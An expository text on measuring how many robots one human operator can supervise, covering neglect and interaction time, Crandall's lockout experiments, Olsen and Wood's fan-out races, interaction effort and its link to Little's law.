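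When an operator serves one robot at a time, the work grows in proportion to the number of robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding military swarms, noted that giving one command to several robots reduces the interaction time per robot and increases fan-out. In the example with a fan-out of 4.5, if a 10-second command could direct five robots as easily as one, the operator could run four groups of five, or 20 robots.

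Fixed averages hide the effect of bad timing. In the example with four robots, the operator has only 5 seconds to spare in each round. If one interaction takes 20 seconds instead of 10, robot 1 has to wait 5 seconds, even though the team is within its fan-out. Because of such waits, the equation's result is closer to an upper limit than to a comfortable team size.

Interaction time probably depends on the number of robots. Olsen and Wood included the time spent choosing which robot to help, and expected this to take longer with more robots. They also expected operators to take longer to get reacquainted with each robot when the robots' situations were more varied. An interface can remove the need to choose by presenting the robots in a fixed order, but Olsen and Goodrich compared this to a security system that shows a guard one camera after another and may miss a fast intruder.

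Even a small increase in interaction time for each extra robot can lower fan-out considerably. Suppose interaction time is 9 + N seconds for a team of N robots, so that it is 10 seconds with one robot and 13 with four. If neglect time is 35 seconds, the operator can manage a team only if

(N − 1) · (9 + N) ≤ 35

If interaction time grows in this way, the limit is about 3.7 robots instead of 4.5, so the operator can supervise only three robots rather than four. The effect is larger for more autonomous robots. With a neglect time of 140 seconds, the limit is about 8.8, compared with 15 from the basic equation.

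In a 2007 experiment by Crandall and Cummings, twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that collected objects from a maze. Average interaction time was only about 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. However, Crandall and Cummings did not count the time spent choosing a robot as interaction time, so the result does not rule out the growth that Olsen and Wood expected.

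Neglect time rose sharply as the teams got larger. People with only a few robots often changed a robot's route before it reached its goal, which shortened its neglect time. Those with more robots left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. The fan-out calculated from the basic equation therefore rose almost in proportion to the size of the team in which Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time and interaction time. Teams performed best with four to six robots, but the equation gave a result in that range only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight.

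## Measuring the curves with one robot and a second task

An experimenter learns little about neglect by watching someone whose only task is to operate one robot. The operator seldom looks away, and can return as soon as the robot seems to be in trouble. To find out how a robot performs after 30 or 60 seconds alone, the experimenter has to give the operator other work and keep them from returning early.

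Crandall first tried a simpler experiment, in which people decided for themselves when to do the second task. Four people steered a wheeled robot around one floor of a university building with a joystick in one hand while answering two-digit addition problems with a mouse in the other. Each drove the course once with direct control and once with shared control, in which the robot used its sonar to turn away from obstacles. With shared control, they spent 57% of their time on arithmetic and completed the course at 85% of the fastest possible pace, compared with 38% and 63% with direct control.

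Shared control therefore freed some of the operators' attention and also improved their driving. But these totals do not give a neglect impact curve, because they do not show how performance changes as the operator's absence grows longer. The robot may not even have been neglected during the arithmetic, since Crandall counted the whole time an unanswered problem was on the screen, and a person could keep pushing the joystick while reading it.

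Researchers still score a second task alongside robot driving. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), for example, recorded how many questions people completed, how long each one took, and how much accuracy they lost compared with a baseline. These scores help compare how much attention different designs leave free. Measuring a neglect impact curve also requires the operator to neglect the robot for known lengths of time.

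### Locking the operator out

Crandall's main experiment controlled the length of each absence:

1. The operator directs a robot for as long as they wish, then clicks a button marked "Done".
2. The software picks a neglect time at random, and the operator cannot direct the robot again until that time has passed.
3. In the meantime, the operator directs a second robot under the same rules. If both robots are locked, the operator does two-digit addition and subtraction.
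4. When the neglect time is over, the software hands the first robot back. If the operator is still busy with the second robot, the first has to wait a little longer.

The software recorded both robots' performance throughout each session. The records from when the operator was away from a robot give the neglect impact curve, and those from after the operator returned to it give the interface efficiency curve. Each robot served as the other's second task, which doubled the data from every session.

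Random absences matter because operators who chose how long to stay away would probably stay away longest when the robot had a clear path. Long absences would then look less harmful than they are.

The range of absences depended on the type of control, because Crandall wanted the longest ones to last until the robot was expected to make almost no progress. Absences lasted 10 to 60 seconds for robots with waypoints and 5 to 30 seconds for robots that took one command at a time. Robots under joystick control stopped as soon as the operator let go, so operators had little reason to click "Done". The software therefore took each of these robots away after ten seconds, set one arithmetic problem, and then gave the operator one of the two robots at random.

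The lockout may have lengthened some interactions. The experimenter told people that the computer would decide when they got a robot back, so they had a reason to make sure it was on course before leaving. An operator who could return at any time might leave sooner. Crandall found that people spent longer with one-command robots in more complex worlds, and thought that people distrusted the robots there and were watching them more closely.

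### Scoring the robots and their worlds

The simulated robots had a top speed of 30 inches (76 cm) per second, and progress toward the goal at that speed earned the maximum performance score of 1. A robot whose remaining route to the goal shrank by 15 inches in one second scored 0.5. The software found the remaining distance with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. Robots that cut corners along the route could briefly exceed the maximum, so the software limited scores to between −1 and 1.

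The maximum does not account for clutter, so even a robot that weaves perfectly between obstacles scores less than 1. A low score in a cluttered maze therefore does not necessarily mean that the robot or its operator is doing badly.

Crandall also needed a number for world complexity, and calculated one between 0 and 1 from each robot's sensors. It combined two estimates:

- *Branching* was the number of open directions beyond the two in a plain corridor, averaged over roughly the last 800 inches of travel.
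- *Clutter* depended on how much the robot's direction, speed and sonar readings were changing.

Two of the mazes had average complexities of about 0.22 and 0.37 when people drove through them with a joystick.

One weakness of this measure is that a lost or stuck robot also changes direction and speed, so some of the recorded clutter may be a result of poor driving instead of its cause. Another problem Crandall noticed is that performance during interactions hardly changed over the middle range of complexity, and sometimes improved slightly as complexity rose. The clutter estimate alone gave more regular results, but Crandall kept both parts because intersections do make a maze harder to navigate.

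To draw the curves, Crandall sorted the scores by complexity, by length of absence, and by half-second steps within each absence or interaction. Even 40 people did not produce scores for every combination. For robots with waypoints, the pairing of complexity and absence with the most data had 51 samples, while some at the extremes had none. A smoothing filter blended each result with its neighbours, so the curves are least reliable for very simple and very complex worlds.

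### Three ways of driving a simulated robot

The 40 participants were undergraduates in computer science and engineering who had never driven the robots. Each completed three ten-minute sessions using two of three interaction schemes, for a total of 120 sessions in 20 simulated mazes.

In *shared remote driving*, the operator steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. In the *point-to-point* scheme, the operator clicked a button to tell the robot what to do at the next intersection, such as turn left. In the *scripted* scheme, the operator placed a series of waypoints on a map for the robot to follow. All three schemes avoided obstacles in the same way and used nearly the same display, so the main difference was how long an instruction remained useful.

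In 2005, Crandall and colleagues published the curves for a world complexity of 0.35, which they considered typical:

| | Shared remote driving | Point-to-point | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 15 | 48 | 57 |
| Time to peak after the operator returns | A few seconds | About ten seconds longer | About ten seconds longer |
| Performance after 30 seconds of neglect | Zero | Zero or close to it | About 40% of capacity |

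A score of zero means different things for the first two schemes. A robot under joystick control stood still. A point-to-point robot that had used up its command kept moving, but it was as likely to move away from the goal as towards it, so its average progress was about zero.

Complexity affected the point-to-point scheme most. At a complexity of 0.2, expected performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 during 30 seconds of neglect. At a complexity of 0.6, performance began at about 0.42 and was close to zero after 12 seconds. The robot could hold just one command, so it needed new instructions after every turn. It also kept no record of which way it had been heading, so an obstacle in a corridor could turn it around and it would not detect the mistake.

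Scripted robots were still making some progress on average after 60 seconds, at every level of complexity that Crandall compared. Their curve also depends on the size of the mazes, because a robot stops when it reaches its last waypoint. The same robots might have kept going for longer on longer journeys.

Crandall and colleagues compared how much attention each scheme needs to do the same amount of work, which a comparison after a fixed absence does not show. They chose a threshold for each scheme that gave an average performance of about 0.30. Shared remote driving needed almost constant attention to reach this level, and point-to-point needed much more attention than scripted.

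The study required 20 hours of test sessions, not counting training, and Crandall and Goodrich acknowledged that such studies are sometimes impractical. Crandall tried to reproduce the curves using sessions from only three people for each scheme. With heavier smoothing, the new curves were usually within 0.2 of the originals, and the schemes compared in much the same way.

An error of 0.2 is still too large for calculating a neglect time. Suppose a robot's performance falls in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.15 over 30 seconds, as the point-to-point figures roughly suggest. Performance reaches a threshold of 0.4 after about 13 seconds. If the measured curve is 0.2 too high, the calculated neglect time is 27 seconds, and if it is 0.2 too low, the robot seems to need attention immediately. Crandall also took the small samples from the original 120 sessions, so they do not show how well three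 new people would have matched the curves. Such a small study may be enough to choose between two very different designs, but not to calculate fan-out.

### Attention demand against performance

A designer can plot each performance threshold on a graph, with the robot's attention demand on the horizontal axis and its average performance on the vertical. Trying many thresholds produces a set of points for each design. The most useful designs have points towards the upper left, where the robot performs well with little attention.

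Crandall found that more attention does not always improve a robot's performance. For the point-to-point scheme at a complexity of 0.2, average performance rose until the robot took up about half of the operator's time, and then fell. Reducing attention demand from 50% to 30% lowered performance only slightly.

This is probably because every interaction begins with a switching interval, however short the absence before it. An operator who returns too often loses more time to switching and leaves the robot too little time to benefit from each command.

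An invented example with numbers similar to Crandall's shows the effect. Suppose every interaction lasts 10 seconds, during which the robot averages 0.3. When the operator leaves, the robot starts at 0.6 and loses 0.015 each second. Over a full cycle with neglect time NT, its average performance is

(10 · 0.3 + 0.6 · NT − 0.0075 · NT²) / (10 + NT)

This gives:

| Neglect time | Attention demand | Average performance |
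|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 67% | 0.39 |
| 10 s | 50% | 0.41 |
| 15 s | 40% | 0.41 |
| 20 s | 33% | 0.40 |
| 30 s | 25% | 0.36 |

Performance peaks at a neglect time of about 12 seconds, when the robot takes roughly 45% of the operator's time. Returning to the robot after 5 seconds requires more attention and produces less work, so a designer would have no reason to choose it.

For a team, a point to the left of the peak may still be better. The operator in this example can run two robots at an attention demand of 50% each, for a combined performance of about 0.8, or four at 25% each, for about 1.4.

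The same graphs can be used to compare designs. When Crandall chose the best threshold for each scheme, scripted robots performed about as well as joystick-controlled ones at most levels of complexity, while taking far less of the operator's time. As complexity increased, point-to-point robots moved fastest towards the lower right of the graph, where robots need more attention and perform worse. In the simplest worlds, however, Crandall and Goodrich found that point-to-point robots performed better than scripted ones but required more attention.

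### A real robot in a condemned building

Crandall warned in 2003 that the simulated results would not carry over directly to real robots. The simulated sensors and movements had no noise, and communication delays were shorter than with a real robot.

In 2005, Crandall and colleagues reported a test of the point-to-point and scripted schemes with a Pioneer II, a wheeled research robot, in a condemned building. The robot had a camera, sonar and a laser range-finder. The experimenters placed boxes to create clutter and maze-like paths, and used one simple layout and one more complex one. The participants were eight college students who had all driven the robot before with a similar interface. The lockout worked as it had in the simulation, but the students played Tetris during the absences.

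The robot reached a higher level of performance under point-to-point control than under scripted control, but its performance fell much faster once the student stopped attending to it. A designer would therefore choose point-to-point control to get the most work from one robot, or scripted control to free the operator's time.

This was less favourable to the scripted scheme than the simulation had been. Crandall and colleagues attributed the change largely to *localization*, which is how a robot works out its own position. The simulated robots always had their exact position, but the real one had only an estimate, so it might drive to a slightly different place from the waypoint a student had put on the map. An error of a metre could put the waypoint behind a box or on the wrong side of a doorway. Point-to-point control is less affected, because a robot told to turn left at the next intersection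 can use its sensors to find the opening.

The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving the same robot better localization. The students were also experienced drivers instead of beginners, their second task was different, and the robot had different sensors. Some of the advantage of point-to-point control had also appeared in the simplest simulated worlds. Still, the results show that simulator curves can mislead a designer about which scheme performs best, so it is safer to measure them again on the real robot.

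### Predicting a team of three

If curves measured with one robot could predict how a team will perform, a designer could compare many possible teams without testing each one. Crandall and colleagues tried to make such predictions in 2003 for teams of three simulated robots.

The experimenters used the point-to-point scheme and a new one called *region of interest*, in which the operator placed a single marker on the map and the robot planned its own route there. If part of the maze was unexplored, the robot chose the path that seemed most likely to lead to the marker. The experimenters sorted the mazes into three levels of complexity by their number of dead ends, which avoided the problems of estimating complexity from the robots' sensors.

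Thirteen volunteers provided the data for the two schemes' curves. They came from a wide range of backgrounds and were aged from 13 to over 50. Each completed six five-minute sessions using the lockout method.

Crandall and colleagues then made predictions for the four possible mixes: three point-to-point robots, two and one, one and two, or three region-of-interest robots. For each mix, they calculated the best average performance that one operator's attention allowed, and converted it into a completion time:

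time = distance one robot has to travel / (30 inches per second × predicted performance)

If each robot had to travel 2,700 inches, for example, a predicted performance of 0.3 would give a time of 300 seconds.

A second group of people then ran the teams. Crandall and colleagues reported 23 people in 2003 and 24 in 2005, though both reports appear to describe the same experiment. The map always had three goals, and a new one appeared whenever a robot collected one. Each session ended when the team had collected nine goals. There were 9 to 15 sessions for each combination of mix and complexity.

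The predicted and actual times were close in simple worlds, and the predictions ranked the four mixes in almost the right order. This ranking is weaker evidence than it may seem, because teams generally finished sooner with more region-of-interest robots. A designer who knew only that this scheme was better could have guessed the order without the curves. Predicting the completion times was a harder test, although the 2005 paper noted that the results were not statistically significant.

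In the complex worlds, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted. These robots needed so much attention that nobody could keep three of them working properly. Operators instead placed the robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, which Crandall and colleagues compared to "zone defense" in sport. They ignored any robot with no goals nearby and attended to the others.

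This worked because any robot could collect any goal. At a performance of 0.3, a robot 600 inches from a goal would take 67 seconds to reach it, while one 200 inches away would take 22. The prediction was based on each robot doing its own share of the driving, so it did not account for sending the closest robot. It also counted idle time as a loss, even though a robot waiting in a useful place could save the team time later.

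The predictions did correctly identify these teams as overloaded. In the cases where the times were wrong, the model had calculated that two robots would be as effective as three. A designer could therefore have used the model as a warning that the operator could not give every robot enough attention, even though it could not predict how people would respond.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a later dissertation, reported the opposite error, that older fan-out models are often too optimistic because they do not separate what a robot can do from how its operator behaves. The two findings are compatible because they concern different predictions. Crandall and colleagues were predicting how quickly a team would finish a shared task, and the operators found a shortcut in zone defence. Fan-out models predict how many robots one person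 can keep working, and zone defence does not help if each robot has its own job.

Even the first experiment had some such effects. Its two robots had separate goals, but they explored the same maze, so each helped fill in the other's map. Crandall and colleagues left measuring teams of interdependent robots to future work.

### Other operators, other work and rare failures

The curves depend on the operator as well as the robot. Crandall and colleagues advised designers to test people with the same skills as the system's eventual users. Students who have just learned to use an interface may need longer to understand a robot's situation than professionals who use it every day. A ten-minute session also does not show how much a professional slows down near the end of a long shift.

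Interaction time may also depend on what the operator was doing before returning to the robot, but Crandall and colleagues did not study how different second tasks affect it. In the simulation, the arithmetic problems replaced the robot's camera picture and controls, but the map stayed on the screen. People could check a locked robot's position between problems, so they might already have known where it was when they regained control. An operator whose other work fills the screen, or is in another room, would probably take longer to catch up.

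Another difference is that the software decided when people returned to each robot. Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014), in *Task switching and cognitively compatible guidance for control of multiple robots*, reanalysed experiments in which operators received guidance on which robot to attend to next. The recommended strategy was demonstrably better than the operators' own, but the guidance did not improve their performance. The researchers had earlier suggested that losing the choice of when to switch might partly explain this. If so, the lockout method could overstate interaction times for operators who choose their own order.

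Averages can also hide long periods of poor performance. With shared remote driving at a complexity of 0.25, robots scored at least 0.2 nearly 70% of the time after about ten seconds of attention. The rest of the time, they were mostly standing still, turning on the spot or moving around obstacles. A designer needs such probabilities to set a threshold based on confidence, and can calculate them from Crandall's records.

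Rare failures are harder to detect. The score measures only progress towards the goal, so a robot that has fallen down a staircase scores zero, the same as one waiting safely at an intersection. Serious failures may also be too rare to appear in the data. With scripted robots, Crandall had at most 51 samples for any pairing of complexity and absence. If a robot fails once in every 200 absences, 51 independent samples have about a 77% chance of including no failures.

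## Measuring fan-out by giving the operator too many robots

Another way to measure fan-out is to give one person many robots and count how many that person keeps busy. Olsen and Wood did this in 2004 with simulated robots in mazes. They wanted to test their activity-time equation, FO = AT / IT, and to compare interfaces without observing interaction time.

### Adding robots or counting active ones

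One method is to repeat a task with more and more robots until the results stop improving. Olsen and Wood called the point where this happens the *fan-out plateau*. They expected performance to fall beyond it in some tasks, because robots the operator does not need may still take up attention.

The plateau shows directly how many robots are worth having, but finding it takes a long time. A designer who expects it to lie between 4 and 12 robots has nine team sizes to test. Ten 20-minute runs at each size would take 30 hours in total.

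In the 2007 maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings, the number of objects that teams collected levelled off at six robots. Teams of six and eight left more robots in the maze when time ran out, and each lost robot took one object off the score, so teams of four did about as well overall as teams of six.

In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues had people search for disaster victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots in a realistic simulation. Performance improved from 4 to 8 robots and got worse from 8 to 12. This fits the expected pattern, but because the study tested only three team sizes, the best number could be anywhere from 5 to 11.

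Olsen and Wood gave each person far more robots than anyone could use, checked at regular intervals how many were active, and averaged the counts. This took less work than measuring a plateau. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) attributes to them a plateau of about eight robots, but they did not measure one, and their graph of a plateau only illustrates the idea.

This method requires testing only one team size, but the team must be large enough. Crandall and Cummings got a reasonable fan-out estimate of about four when people had eight robots. The estimate was lower with smaller teams, since someone with only two robots cannot keep three active.

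A large surplus of robots also has a drawback, because the operator has to ignore the extra ones. Olsen and Wood accepted this because they mainly wanted to compare designs and did not think ignoring unneeded robots would affect the comparison. The count also includes every robot making progress towards its goal, even if it is searching somewhere another robot has already been.

### Why neglect time came out too long

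Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They placed a simulated robot at a random point in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. The resulting times did not fit the fan-out equation. Videotapes showed that people left the robots alone for much less time than the times measured this way.

One reason was that people redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, a habit Olsen and Goodrich had noted. People also doubted that the robots could get around small obstacles, so they set nearby goals, which the robots soon reached and then needed new ones. Finally, the measurement did not show how much of a robot's working time overlapped with the operator's attention to it.

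These errors can greatly change the estimated fan-out. Suppose a robot can run alone for 30 seconds, but its operator usually redirects it after 15, and each interaction takes 5 seconds. The basic equation gives a fan-out of 1 + 30/5 = 7 using the time the robot can run alone, but only 1 + 15/5 = 4 using the time the operator usually leaves it alone.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, found that experience affects when people step in to help a robot. In their study, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems, and each person could step in once per system by giving the robot a waypoint. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got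 stuck against a wall, because it sometimes solved such problems in that time.

The robot did not explore a significantly larger area after the novices' early interventions than it did without help. However, the people in this experiment had only one robot to watch, and only five of them were experienced. Operators with more to do may be slower to interfere, as Crandall and Cummings found with larger teams. A neglect time measured without an operator might therefore be less misleading for a busy operator than for an idle one.

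Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time, which they measured while people used the robots. Activity time is shorter if the operator steps in early or sets nearby goals, and it avoids the problem of overlap.

A disadvantage of activity time is that it depends on the operator as well as the robot. A robot's activity time may increase because its software has improved or because people have learned to trust it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can.

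Measuring activity time also requires a way to detect when a robot stops making progress. This was easy in the mazes, because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. It would be harder with a robot that sometimes has to move away from its goal to avoid a threat or an obstacle.

### Three robots with the same interface

Olsen and Wood used three types of simulated robot:

- The *simple* robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle.
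- The *bounce* robot bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer, but it never backed up, so dead ends trapped it.
- The *plan* robot could sense all the obstacles within a certain radius. After every movement, it planned the shortest path to the reachable point nearest its goal. It could avoid small dead ends, but not those that extended beyond its sensors.

All three had the same interface, in which the operator set each robot's goal by dragging a small square on the map. The task was to have robots touch every target in the maze as quickly as possible. A program generated random mazes with a chosen size, obstacle density and number of targets, and checked that robots could reach all the targets.

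Doing the same with real robots would have required a fleet of 15, five of each type. The simulated robots never crashed or broke down, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones. For this reason, Olsen and Wood expected real robots to have different activity times, but they did not think the difference would affect the equation.

### When the task has no use for more robots

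The early runs gave low fan-outs because of *task saturation*, the point at which another robot would not help with the task, even if the operator could run one. An experimenter who counts active robots may mistake this limit for a limit on the operator's attention.

All the robots started in the upper left corner of the maze, where there was too little room to get many of them moving. The edge of the unexplored area grew as the search went on, but by then people were concentrating on the robots in front and seldom moved the others forward. Nobody worked with the robots for more than two hours, so there was no time to teach people better strategies. Olsen and Wood solved the problem by spreading the robots evenly around the outside of the maze, although a real search would rarely begin that way.

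Olsen and Wood had also planned to compare two displays, one that showed the whole maze and one that hid each area until a robot had visited it. The two displays turned out to create different tasks. People who could see the whole maze only had to guide robots to known targets, which did not take many robots, while people who started with most of it hidden had to explore to find the targets. All the later tests used hidden mazes.

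Some saturation remained even then. In 18 runs by eight people using plan robots, the average number of active robots rose as people got them moving, then fell as they found the targets. It fell more slowly than the number of remaining targets, because the last one or two targets could be in any unexplored area. A fan-out averaged over the whole run therefore includes periods when the robots had less to do.

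In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo encountered task saturation when they compared people working alone with people working in pairs. Every 30 seconds, they counted the robots each person was controlling, then averaged the counts over 20 minutes. When searching five buildings for bombs, people working alone controlled an average of 3.47 robots, compared with 2.19 for each member of a pair.

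Each pair had the same six robots and five buildings to share, so neither person had the surplus that the method requires. The result therefore doesn't show that working in a pair made people worse at supervising robots. Whetten and colleagues also reported no significant difference in bombs found per person, though people working alone averaged 5 and members of pairs averaged 3.56. A low count of active robots can mean that the work has run out, that other people are doing it, or that the operator is overloaded.

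### Races for prize money

Motivation also affected the early results. Olsen and Wood paid students to run the robots one person at a time, after about 30 minutes of training with each type. Some just passed the time and collected their money, and their fan-outs were often low even though the videotapes showed they could easily have done better.

The solution was to hold races. Eight people sat in a room with identical workstations and mazes, and the fastest three in each race won cash prizes. Fan-outs became much higher and varied less from person to person.

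In the first competition, each person had 18 robots and 10 targets, and obstacles filled 35% of the maze. Everyone ran two races with simple robots, three with bounce robots and three with plan robots, for a total of 64 runs. A second competition was identical except that obstacles filled 22% of the maze.

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, so they had to test the equation in another way. They reasoned that interaction time should depend on the interface, which was the same for every robot. If the equation is correct, dividing activity time by fan-out should then give the same result for all three types, however much their abilities differ. They called this result *interaction effort*:

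IE = AT / FO

They avoided calling interaction effort a time because they considered their measurements of activity time and fan-out to be only good estimates. It is therefore a relative scale for comparing interfaces and does not give the actual interaction time for any of them.

The results were:

| Robot | Obstacles | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
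| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The plan robots gained most from the sparser mazes. Their activity time rose by 68% and their fan-out by 78%, so people kept about half of the 18 robots moving on average.

Interaction effort varied much less than activity time. The longest activity time in the table is more than five times the shortest, but the highest effort is only 26% above the lowest. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant differences in effort between the robot types in either competition and took this as support for the equation.

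Fan-out rose roughly in proportion to activity time, but the results don't prove that effort was exactly constant. Only eight people took part in each competition, so a real difference in effort between the bounce robots (3.38) and the plan robots (2.69) might not have reached significance.

### A smaller screen

If interaction effort measures the quality of an interface, a worse interface should increase it. Olsen and Wood tested this by repeating the races in the denser mazes at a screen resolution of 800 × 600 instead of 1600 × 1200. The maze no longer fitted on the screen, so people had to scroll.

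| Robot | Fan-out without scrolling | Fan-out with scrolling | Effort without scrolling | Effort with scrolling | Increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 46% |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.47 | 25% |
| Plan | 5.11 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 26% |

Effort rose for every robot, as expected, but activity times probably changed much less. Multiplying effort by fan-out gives activity times of roughly 5.0, 8.6 and 14.4 with scrolling, compared with measured times of 4.36, 7.82 and 14.42 without it. The robots worked for at least as long after each command with scrolling, so the lower fan-outs came from the interface.

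However, effort was no longer the same for all three types. The simple robots required significantly more effort than the bounce or plan robots, which did not differ significantly from each other. This contradicted the prediction, since all three types still had the same interface.

Olsen and Wood attributed the difference to the simple robots' low fan-out of 1.12, which meant people were spending nearly all their time on one robot. They did little planning and mostly gave one command after another. With the other robots, they spent more time planning and less entering commands. Scrolling may have slowed command entry more than planning, which would explain why it affected the simple robots most.

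### Faster robots

Olsen and Wood investigated low fan-outs further by varying the robots' speed, which changes activity time but not the robots' intelligence or interface. They returned to the larger display and denser mazes, and used only simple and bounce robots. The last column below, which is not part of their results, multiplies fan-out by speed to show how much ground the whole team covered in a given time.

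| Robot | Speed | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort | Fan-out × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.21 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.26 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Bounce | 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bounce | 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bounce | 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bounce | 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
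| Bounce | 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

At the highest speed, people could not keep even one simple robot moving all the time, and effort rose to 3.67. Olsen and Wood concluded that the equation does not fully describe very low fan-out. The rise seems to occur only when fan-out is very close to 1, since effort was still normal for simple robots with a fan-out of 1.21.

The bounce robots differed in that effort fell as speed increased. Olsen and Wood suggested that people running fewer robots at once spent less time monitoring and switching between them, both of which are part of interaction time.

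The last column shows why a designer should not maximise fan-out alone. Bounce robots had their highest fan-out at the lowest speed, but they covered 82% more ground at the highest speed. Simple robots covered little more ground when their speed was tripled, because people could not give commands fast enough to use the extra speed.

### Interaction effort as the time between commands

There is another way to interpret these results, which goes beyond what Olsen and Wood wrote. Suppose an operator gives C commands during a race that lasts T seconds. Each command starts one period of activity with an average length of AT, so the total activity of all the robots is C · AT. Dividing by the length of the race gives the average number of active robots:

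FO = C · AT / T

Rearranging this gives

AT / FO = T / C

The right-hand side, the length of the race divided by the number of commands, is the average time between commands. For example, if an operator gives 200 commands in 600 seconds and each command keeps a robot active for 15 seconds, an average of five robots are active. Interaction effort is 15/5 = 3 seconds, and the operator gives a command every 600/200 = 3 seconds on average.

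This is a case of *Little's law*, a result from the mathematics of queues that the average number of things in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. If 60 customers enter a shop every hour and stay for half an hour on average, the shop contains 30 customers on average. In the mazes, periods of robot activity correspond to the customers, and each command is an arrival.

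*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proved that the law holds exactly over any finite period, even if the arrival rate changes. The law therefore applies to a race in which the operator gives fewer commands towards the end. If some robots are still moving when the race finishes, their activity counts only up to that moment.

The relation between fan-out, activity time and interaction effort is therefore true almost by definition, and only errors in sampling or averaging could have produced a result that contradicted it. The races instead tested whether people give commands at the same rate with different robots.

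The average time between commands stayed at around three seconds, if the activity times are in seconds. People could have taken longer over each command to a plan robot, for example because its goals were farther away. Since they didn't, people using this interface could turn longer activity times into a nearly proportional increase in fan-out.

An interaction effort of 3 does not show that each interaction took three seconds. The time between commands equals interaction time only if the operator is always busy with the robots. If someone spends three seconds on each interaction and then daydreams for two, interaction effort is 5. Task saturation also raises interaction effort when the operator has to wait for something useful to do. The prizes and surplus robots were therefore needed to make interaction effort a reasonable substitute for interaction time.

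Unnecessary commands cause the opposite error. Suppose the operator in the example repeats each command halfway through the robot's 15-second movement. Five robots are still active on average, but activity time falls to 7.5 seconds and interaction effort falls from 3 to 1.5. The interface appears twice as good although the robots do no more work. A designer comparing two interfaces should check that the one with lower effort also has a higher fan-out or finishes the task sooner.

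A full test of the equation would need a separate measurement of interaction time, such as the timings that *FleetScape* took from pilot studies.

The time between commands suggests another reason why effort rises when fan-out is close to 1. An operator who attends to only one robot may wait for it to finish moving before giving the next command, so the interval would depend on how long the robot moves as well as on the interface. The figures for the fastest simple robots are consistent with one robot moving for about 3.3 seconds and then standing still for 0.4 seconds before its next command.

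### How the averages affect the results

The published figures for interaction effort do not exactly equal average activity time divided by average fan-out. For simple robots in the first competition, 4.36/1.46 is 2.99, but Olsen and Wood gave 3.06. They probably calculated effort for each run and then averaged the results.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose one person gives a command every 2 seconds and another every 4 seconds, and activity time is 4 seconds for both. Their fan-outs are 2 and 1. The average of their interaction efforts is 3 seconds, but dividing the average activity time by the average fan-out gives 4/1.5 = 2.67 seconds, because the second method gives more weight to the person with the higher fan-out.

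In all 14 cases for which Olsen and Wood published the three figures, effort is at least the ratio of the averages, allowing for rounding. This suggests that in runs with the same type of robot, fan-out tended to be higher when commands were faster.

The difference is usually small, but it affects the results for bounce robots at different speeds. The published efforts fall from 3.51 at the lowest speed to 2.53 at the highest, a drop of 28%. The ratios of the averages are 3.05, 3.09, 2.92, 2.43 and 2.49, a drop of only 18%, with most of it between speeds 9 and 12. By speed 9, fan-out had already fallen by more than half, from 4.44 to 1.97, while the ratio had changed little. This weakens the evidence that effort falls steadily as people have fewer robots to monitor.

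## Waiting, switching and uneven times

The fan-out equation uses one average figure for interaction time. An interaction has several parts, however, and some of them probably take longer in a larger team. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, named four:

- *vehicle monitoring and selection*, or choosing which robot to attend to
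- *context switching and acquisition*, or working out what that robot has been doing and what has happened to it
- *planning and problem solving*, or deciding what it should do next
- *command expression*, or entering the instructions

Olsen and Wood expected that choosing a robot would take longer in a larger team. Regaining context probably takes longer too, because the operator has been away from the robot for longer and has dealt with more of the others. Planning and entering commands concern only one robot, so they should take about the same time in a team of any size.

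### Interaction time in a growing team

Suppose that each extra robot adds half a second to choosing and half a second to regaining context. The other figures in this example are also invented:

| Part of the interaction | One robot | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a robot | 0 s | 2.5 s |
| Regaining context | 2 s | 4.5 s |
| Planning | 4 s | 4 s |
| Entering the command | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 8 s | 13 s |

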